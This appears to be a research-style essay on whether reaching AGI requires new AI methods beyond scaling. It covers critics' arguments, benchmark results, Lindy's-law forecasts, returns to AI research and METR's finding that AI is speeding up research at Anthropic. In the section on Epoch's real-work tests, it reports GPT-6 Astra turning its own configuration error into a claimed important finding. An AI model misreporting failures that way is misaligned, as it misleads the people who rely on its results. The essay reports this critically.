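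| Sutskever | Generalization as good as people's | An undisclosed method, at his company Safe Superintelligence |

Some people think human-level AI has already arrived. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said so when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, where several of the critics expect today's methods to fail.

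### Predicting the physical world

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. His explanation, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), is that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about the real world is much less so.

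He also argues from the amount of data children take in. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a summit in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In a version he has often given, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the optic nerve carries around 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. The amount of raw data is a crude measure, though, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. People who are blind from birth also grow up with normal intelligence without this visual data.

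LeCun's proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a camera films a car passing some trees. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next frame wastes effort on the leaves, whose movements nobody could predict. JEPA avoids this by predicting a description of the scene:

1. An encoder turns the current frames into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor takes that list, and sometimes a proposed action, and estimates the list for a later moment.
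3. Another encoder turns the later frames into a list, and training reduces the difference between the two.

The encoders can turn a scene into a list of numbers that includes the car's position and omits the leaves. But they could also reduce the prediction error to zero by producing the same list for every scene, which would carry no information about the scene, so the training has to prevent this. Once trained, the system can plan by using the predictor to test sequences of actions and choosing the one that ends closest to a goal.

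The evidence for JEPA is still thin. Tech Times describes papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 that supported the design's training target in theory but found that current models are brittle. JEPA is a neural network trained by backpropagation, so LeCun wants to keep neural networks but change what they learn to predict.

### Learning on the job

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, complains in Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* that models go back to the same parameters at the start of each new interaction. A new employee might be slow for a month and good after a year, but a model in the same job would start each day without what it had learned before, apart from any notes it could read.

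Developers can't easily fix this by continuing to train the model. Adjusting weights to fit new examples tends to damage what those weights already store, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta also reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. They addressed this by continually resetting a small number of little-used units.

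Sutton wants an agent with no separate training phase. In his OaK design, the agent picks out features of its experience, sets itself the task of producing them, learns a skill for each and then learns what each skill leads to. It can then plan with skills instead of single movements. OaK is mostly a research plan so far, partly because it needs networks that can learn continually without forgetting.

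In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, makes a related argument about AI companies' spending. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that most of this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares this work to the building of expert systems because companies are again paying specialists to write down how they reason, now as training examples instead of rules.

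Patel accepts that for a common skill, such as using a browser, it's more efficient to teach it once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. But he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of such tasks, so building a training program for each would never be worthwhile.

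### Abstraction and generalization

Marcus's central example dates from the 1990s, when he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it would typically answer 1110. Each output unit had its own weights, so what the other units learned about copying did not transfer to the last one. A symbolic rule such as "output = x" works for any x. Transformers use the same weights at every position, which avoids this failure, but Marcus thinks networks still generalize unreliably when a case differs enough from their training.

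Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this definition, enough training data can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent. He wants a machine to handle a new task by writing a short program out of reusable parts. If the program has five steps and each step could be any of 20 operations, there are 3.2 million programs to try. If a neural network can narrow each step to three likely operations, only 243 are left. AlphaGo divided the work in the same way, with a neural network suggesting likely moves and a search testing them.

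Sutskever accepts that scaling will keep bringing improvements but doubts that a hundredfold increase would transform everything, according to quotations collected in the blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I*. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two programming students. One practises contest problems for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, only more so. He said that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and that this explains why they can excel on tests but bring back an old bug while fixing a new one.

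Sutskever's diagnosis overlaps with Chollet's, but unlike Chollet, he has not published a specific remedy, so it is impossible to say whether he is looking for a new paradigm or a better way of training existing networks.

### The case for extending today's methods

Dario Amodei expects present methods to suffice mainly because of the trend. He told Patel in February 2026 that AI companies might well solve continual learning within a year or two, and that models could get most of the way without it. Supporters of this view also point to in-context learning. A model can read a company's documents before it starts a task, and if enough of them fit in its context, it may not need to change its weights.

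In a more ambitious version, companies would train models until they could do AI research, and the models would then discover how to learn from experience. Patel found this very implausible, because researchers have been working on the problem for most of a century and the models would lack a basic ability that children have. His reason looks weaker after the 3-SAT result of October 2026, since a model without that ability solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades.

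But a 3-SAT algorithm is easy to check, whereas checking an idea for training a better AI may take a long and expensive experiment. Epoch AI has begun to test directly whether AI can do this kind of research. The early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) is that it cannot yet do so.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position in between. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that AGI may need one or two big innovations, and that his company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. The post also points out that anyone who said after GPT-4 that nothing else was needed would have been wrong, since reasoning models and tool use came later. Both were real advances, but developers added them to transformers, which is the kind of extension that people who expect present methods to suffice have in mind.

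### Altman's bet on another architecture

In early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a talk that he would bet there is "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as the transformer was over the LSTM. He suggested using AI to help find it. Marcus reported this in a newsletter post, *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, and called it a significant retreat from Altman's claim about fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

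In the words Marcus quotes, Altman expects a better architecture to exist but doesn't call it necessary for human-level AI. Another gain as large as the transformer's, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 350-fold, would be worth finding even if present methods would eventually reach human level. Altman's remark is still evidence against the idea that the transformer is the last big change of design, especially since he has more reason than most people to say that it is.

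### What the 76% survey asked

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American AI association, published a report on the future of AI research. In the report's survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Critics of scaling often cite this as a finding that 76% of AI researchers think scaling will not lead to AGI.

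The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them from universities. They were volunteers, so they may not represent the field, and probably few of them train the largest models.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. "Scaling up" means making something bigger, so a person who expects success from a new way of training neural networks should answer "unlikely". LeCun and Sutskever, who are both building neural networks, could give that answer. Even Hassabis could, if one or two big innovations are still needed. The panel took the answer to suggest doubt that current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient, which goes somewhat beyond the question. A separate finding was that a majority of respondents doubted neural networks alone would be enough. People who quote the 76% as evidence for symbolic AI are using the wrong number.

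It's also unclear what counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months before the report, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of scaling, and others as something new. The respondents answered before any AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Barriers that fell

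Several critics have made predictions specific enough to check. In a 2022 interview, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object moves too, but he believed no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could correctly say that the object would move.

LeCun also argued that long answers must go wrong. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, and the model cannot recover from errors, then a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 10,000-token answer has about a 0.005% chance. The arithmetic is correct, but reasoning models write answers longer than this and still solve hard problems. The mistaken assumption is that models cannot recover, since those trained with reinforcement learning often notice an error and try something else.

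In the same year, Marcus listed five things that he didn't expect AI to do by 2029, and said he would accept any three of them as AGI:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- Read a novel and answer questions about it reliably
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

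The last has nearly been met, now that a model has translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Models also write programs much longer than 10,000 lines, though "reliably" and "bug-free" are high standards that few people would meet. No robot can cook in an arbitrary kitchen. These results fit LeCun's recent statements better than his old ones, because models have learned a surprising amount from text about how objects behave, but this hasn't made robots competent.

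Even there, language models have made some progress. Willison (2026) describes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* how they became very good at building three-dimensional models in the four months to November 2026. He also gave two Claude models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. Both tasks are spatial, but the models did them by writing code and calculating, without having to handle an object, so their success is only weak evidence that a language model could control a robot's hand.

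The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles were meant to require the quick learning that Chollet cares about, and scores on them rose sharply in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had made up for the games. ARC Prize calls the notes a "code-like symbolic model".

Marcus and Chollet can reasonably say that this supports their view that such tasks need explicit symbols. But a neural network invented the notation when it was useful, without anyone having to build in a symbolic component, so it is doubtful that developers need a separate method to get this kind of abstraction.

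### Practice at a board game

Sutton's objection has had the most direct test. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, in which models play the first part of Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness adventure game played mostly with cards. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized how to win, and it needs little spatial reasoning. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives. Each model plays ten games, and only the last two count. Between games, models can learn only from the notes they write and from summaries of what they have done so far.

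At launch, the models didn't improve even over 30 games. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) traces their low scores partly to "fatigue". Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Good players deal with dangerous animals and obstacles before pursuing an objective, but the models tended to rush ahead.

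| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models also hardly experimented. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck, yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an expert's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not their only problem.

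Scores rose sharply in September, at first because of a single overpowered card. GPT-6 Astra exploited it to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning rather than whether a model could find one trick.

A model might score well because it started out better rather than because it learned, so Epoch AI compares its score after eight practice games with its score when it has to do its best immediately. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the difference was zero or negative for the models available in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three.

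Soon afterwards Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 became the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports this result, and its title fairly reflects how much changed in five months. The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, 13 of whom finished, and measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two. That may overstate their learning, because they knew the first games didn't count.

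This weakens the claim that models need a new method to learn from experience, because these models learned by taking better notes, with their weights unchanged. Patel had predicted something like it when he wrote that continual learning would arrive in stages, as in-context learning did, rather than in a single breakthrough. But ten games take a person only 20 to 40 hours, while a skilled job takes years to learn. Notes may not be enough for the parts of a skill that people can't put into words, such as recognizing a macrophage. Developers may also have trained these models on similar games, which Epoch AI had said in July would probably raise the scores.

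### Real research tasks

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Graders held the models to the same standards as employees, so a score of 100% would mean the company could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

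The models made some mistakes that a person with the same technical skill would not make. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a chart, but it crammed in so much information that the point was lost.

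*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six newer models met the standard on any of the tasks. In research they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index.

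Sutskever's diagnosis fits these results best. The models contain a great deal of knowledge and do well on tests, but they are much weaker at identifying which result matters or whether their own experiment worked. The results are weaker evidence about whether a new method is necessary. If the October and November scores are comparable, one new version of Fable raised the average by 17 points, so the weakness is shrinking quickly in at least one company's models.

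Epoch AI has already removed one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the company now partly automates this work. That required no new paradigm, but the task was unusually well defined. Hong and colleagues found that models did worst on open-ended work that calls for judgement, which is the hardest kind to turn into a reward for reinforcement learning.

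## How should forecasts allow for new methods?

Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a given level has to assume something about methods nobody has invented yet. Forecasters can extend the trend in AI's abilities, assuming it already reflects new methods arriving from time to time, or they can model compute and software separately and count new methods as software. But forecasters who think today's methods will never be enough have to estimate how long the missing breakthrough will take.

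### Extending a trend, whole or in parts

Extending a trend works if new methods keep arriving about as often as before and bring gains of about the same size. The forecast also depends heavily on which period's trend is extended. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, two years at the pace of non-reasoning models would add 12 points, while two years at the pace since reasoning models arrived would add 28. A forecaster who uses the faster rate assumes either that reinforcement learning will keep producing large gains or that another method will replace it soon enough to maintain the pace.

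A trend can also accelerate when the growth rates behind it stay the same. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company did. The best AI scores on record could start to rise faster for the same reason if a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly.

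Forecasters often use "effective compute" to model growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency separately. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which developers would have needed to increase compute to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold.

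Forecasters can also use this approach to estimate the effect of a slowdown in one part. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If a chip shortage cuts compute growth to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold, which is about 28% slower on a logarithmic scale. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because the gains from some methods, including the transformer, depend on growing compute.

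### Lindy's law

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimated the wait for a breakthrough. He was answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Alexander accepted the premise for the sake of argument but denied that the conclusion follows.

He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Suppose today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one big advance and the next. There is then a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap. If so, the nine years since the transformer make up at least three-quarters of the gap, and at most three years remain. In general, if the last advance came *a* years ago:

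chance that the next comes within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

For a = 9, this gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander also considered an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, and got a 25% chance within about five years. Many people who expect language models alone to reach AGI also think it will take three to five years, so the need for a new paradigm is no reason to put off the problem.

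The same formula gives a 10% chance that the next advance takes more than 81 years. It makes very long waits likely enough that the average wait is infinite. The formula is therefore almost useless for predicting when the next advance will come, but this doesn't weaken Alexander's argument, which depends only on a serious chance of an early breakthrough.

### Which advances count?

The result also depends heavily on which past advance a forecaster treats as comparable. Alexander's own list of landmarks, which also includes chatbots trained with human feedback, gives very different answers:

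| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years | 71% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years | 56% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years | 36% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years | 24% |
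| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years | 8% |

Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because of what the critics say. LeCun wants to keep deep learning and replace language models, so the advance he expects is about as big as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which is a bigger change. Someone who thinks even multilayer networks were a mistake should expect a much longer wait.

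Lindy's law uses only the time since the last advance. A forecaster could instead use the average rate of past advances. If multilayer networks, deep learning and the transformer are the only three advances large enough to count in the 70 years since 1956, the average is one every 23 years. If advances arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 12%, about half of Alexander's figure. The chance of waiting more than 81 years also falls, from 10% to 3%.

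The past offers only a weak check on the formula, because there are just two cases and the person choosing the dates knows what happened. In 2009, 42 years after multilayer networks, the formula would have given a 2% chance of an equally big advance within a year, and on Alexander's dates deep learning arrived the next year. In 2016 it would have given a 14% chance, and the transformer followed.

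AGI might also need more than one advance. Different critics ask for models of the physical world, learning on the job and better generalization, and these may be separate problems. If advances come once every 23 years on average, there is a 35% chance of at least one in the next decade but only a 7% chance of at least two.

Alexander calls Lindy's law a "useful upper bound" on the wait for new methods because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. He accepts that the easiest discoveries come first, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out, and that AI will soon contribute to the research too.

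Forecasters who aren't sure whether AGI needs a new method can make a forecast for each case and weight it by how likely that case is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough and, if they are, a 60% chance of AGI within five years. If they are not, a new method has to arrive within three years to leave two for development, and the transformer row puts the chance of that at 25%. The overall chance of AGI within five years is then 42.5%, so doubt about present methods lowers the forecast considerably but doesn't imply that AGI is far off.

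### Would a new method continue the old trend?

Alexander also argued that the best forecast extends the present trend, even if language models eventually stall. Companies would spend a few months trying alternatives that researchers had already proposed, and progress would resume "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". He expects little delay in scaling up an alternative, because the companies already own the computers. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to building up compute.

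Recent history partly supports him. Good internet text was running short by 2025, which should have slowed progress, but reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. The rate did not stay the same, though. Epoch AI found a steeper trend for reasoning models. These models also arrived before progress had stalled, so they are not a clear case of a new method restarting it.

Earlier changes of method went less smoothly. After expert systems failed in the late 1980s, AI lost funding and interest for years. Today's companies have far more money and many more ideas to try, so another long slump seems less likely. But their chips suit transformers, and a method that needs different hardware might not benefit from their compute at first. If Steven Byrnes is right about a brain-like method, that method would start far below the trend and then pass it very quickly. The past rate of progress is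 a sensible middle guess, but it could be much too high or much too low.

### When AI does the research

If AI takes over AI research, the wait for a new method may depend more on how much research gets done than on how many years pass. If research went 2.5 times as fast, the nine-year median in the transformer row would fall to 3.6 years, and the time to reach a 25% chance would fall from three years to just over one. This assumes that AI speeds up the search for new methods as much as the refinement of old ones.

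Experts disagree about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes some observers who think full automation could lead to a rapid acceleration that people struggle to understand or control. Others see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Much of the disagreement concerns a number that forecasters call the returns to research effort, or r. In Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, doubling the total research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so software becomes twice as efficient if r is 1 and four times as efficient if r is 2.

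To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the one before, so what matters is whether the amount of research done per year has more than doubled. If the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Efficiency gain per doubling of effort | Time for the second doubling | Time for five doublings | Efficiency after five |
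| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 17 months | 11 years | 6× |
| 1 | 2× | 12 months | 5 years | 32× |
| 2 | 4× | 6 months | 23 months | 1,024× |

If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, which people call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty.

Ho describes two opposing corrections to estimates of r. Many estimates assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year, while his best guess is tenfold. Tenfold is about twice as much as threefold on a logarithmic scale, so this correction roughly doubles r. But much of the past gain may have come from methods that work better with more training compute, which would hardly grow during a short explosion. If software progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, r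 should be halved, which almost cancels the first correction.

Experiments need compute too. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. An AI with thousands of ideas might have to wait for the chips to test them. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but he still gives about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a year.

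### Could a shortage of data stop it?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Better software gets the same ability from less compute and data, so the process doesn't depend on a growing supply of text. The essay identifies two likely causes of delay.

The first is quality. Developers now improve their data by filtering it and paying experts for demonstrations, which brings the data closer to the level of the best human work. Beyond that level there are no human examples to copy, so AI would have to create better ones itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.

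The other is what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models have learned a great deal about transformers from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about them. If an AI invented a replacement, no such collection would exist for it. The next model could read the inventor's paper, but models learn far less from one document than people do. An AI system doing research could therefore match human researchers at improving transformers but fall behind them on its own invention. Developers could make up for this by generating a large set of examples or by finding training methods that need fewer.

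Forethought's central claim is that these handicaps apply about equally at every stage. In the example with r = 2, the doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the handicap doubled at every stage, the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to think it won't grow like that, including that better learning methods would remove the paradigm tax permanently. However, nobody has seen an AI go through even one such stage.

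The essay expresses less confidence about the period before an explosion. There is plenty of data on programming but much less on good judgement in research, so companies may have to record researchers at work or build practice tasks for each part of their jobs. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

### Agents in a speed contest

In July 2026, METR published a small, direct comparison of AI and human researchers. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

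METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, to cover the model's own running costs and GPU time, and let them work alone for up to five days. For each model it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which a person would start to make more progress than the AI for the same money.

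GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. A speedup of this size equals one or two human contributions, in a contest where people had put in about $250,000 worth of work.

The dollar figures depend strongly on the estimate of human costs:

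| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The kind of work the agents did is more relevant to new methods. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, and particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But he or she called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR also found that original human contributions took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as ones adapted from elsewhere. An agent that is good at tuning may therefore be far from replacing the people who find new methods, though companies have released much stronger models since then.

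The human record also gives some evidence about r. As the time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, the cost of a 1% gain hardly changed. If that continued, r would be far above 1, but METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Early in the contest, a 1% gain had cost only about $200, but those contributors were mostly borrowing ideas that others had already paid to develop.

### Is AI already speeding up a leading company?

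METR staff then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying research at Anthropic. They analyzed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main results:

- Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
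- Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.
- METR's overall judgement is about twofold on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

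Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published its main conclusions freely. But the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders can't see.

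The published scores also allow more than one reading. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only Anthropic's public models, one could argue for a single jump when the larger Mythos models appeared and no other change in the rate of progress. Adding the unreleased models rules that out. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from building a larger model might not happen again, while a steeper slope could continue.

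Other measurements of AI's help with technical work are lower. In an early 2025 experiment by METR (2026), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools. In a later round, developers from the same group took an estimated 18% less time, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The true saving may be larger, because the later experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that gained most from AI. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These findings don't contradict the Anthropic result, because the people studied used older or weaker models, but they are a reason for caution about self-reported speedups.

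### From a doubled pace to a forecast

If AI doubles overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from both compute and software. If the two contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
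2. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12-fold. Cotra thinks this matches the calculation surprisingly well, but both numbers are uncertain. The square root in step 2 is a convenient assumption, and a somewhat different balance between labour and compute would change the answer a lot.

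Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code its staff add. In a LessWrong discussion of an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa, a reader pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time on other work that AI couldn't speed up, and every project needed both that work and coding, code output could at most double. Either AI is helping with the other work too, or much of the extra code is worth little.

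In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, treats the result as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling without extra compute refutes the view that a lack of experiments would block any large speedup. It doesn't show that compute will never become the limit, or that software would keep improving if training runs stopped growing.

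The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has made a more definite forecast with the help of its own model. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup is five months ahead of the scenario. Their milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.

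That is a large change to base on one company's results. If we use METR's range of 1.3 to 3 instead of 2, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. Forecasts like this also assume that more research will produce new methods. If AI is much better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones, the milestone could come years later even if the measured pace stays high.

### How much warning would there be?

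A one-off jump in capability is most dangerous close to the threshold, while a change of slope matters more over long periods. Suppose a dangerous ability lies 140 points above today's best score on a capability index that rises by 14 points a year, which gives ten years of warning. A jump of 14 points would cut that warning by one year, and a doubling of the slope would cut it by five. If the ability were only 14 points away, the same jump would remove all the warning, and the doubled slope would remove six months.

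Gradual progress lets governments and companies agree on a response in advance and act when a measurement passes a set level. Anthropic's safety policy works partly like this. Cotra explains that one of its thresholds applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company said in early November that it "may imminently" do so.

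Even a gradual change may be hard to recognise in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review almost four months after that date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included, so progress that looks steady inside a company could look sudden to everyone else.

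Limited access to information therefore accounts for much of the lost warning, and governments could widen that access before they know how fast AI will improve. They could require companies to report what unreleased models can do and to let outside evaluators publish more of their findings. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

If research feeds back on itself with r above 1, waiting for clear proof is riskier. In the example with r = 2, a government that waits out the first year to be sure has at most one more year before efficiency would theoretically become infinite. Physical limits would prevent that, but several years' worth of ordinary progress could still happen within months. According to METR, AI developers have identified the automation of AI research as something to monitor and prepare for. Work on a law that takes two years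 to pass would have to start before the evidence was clear.

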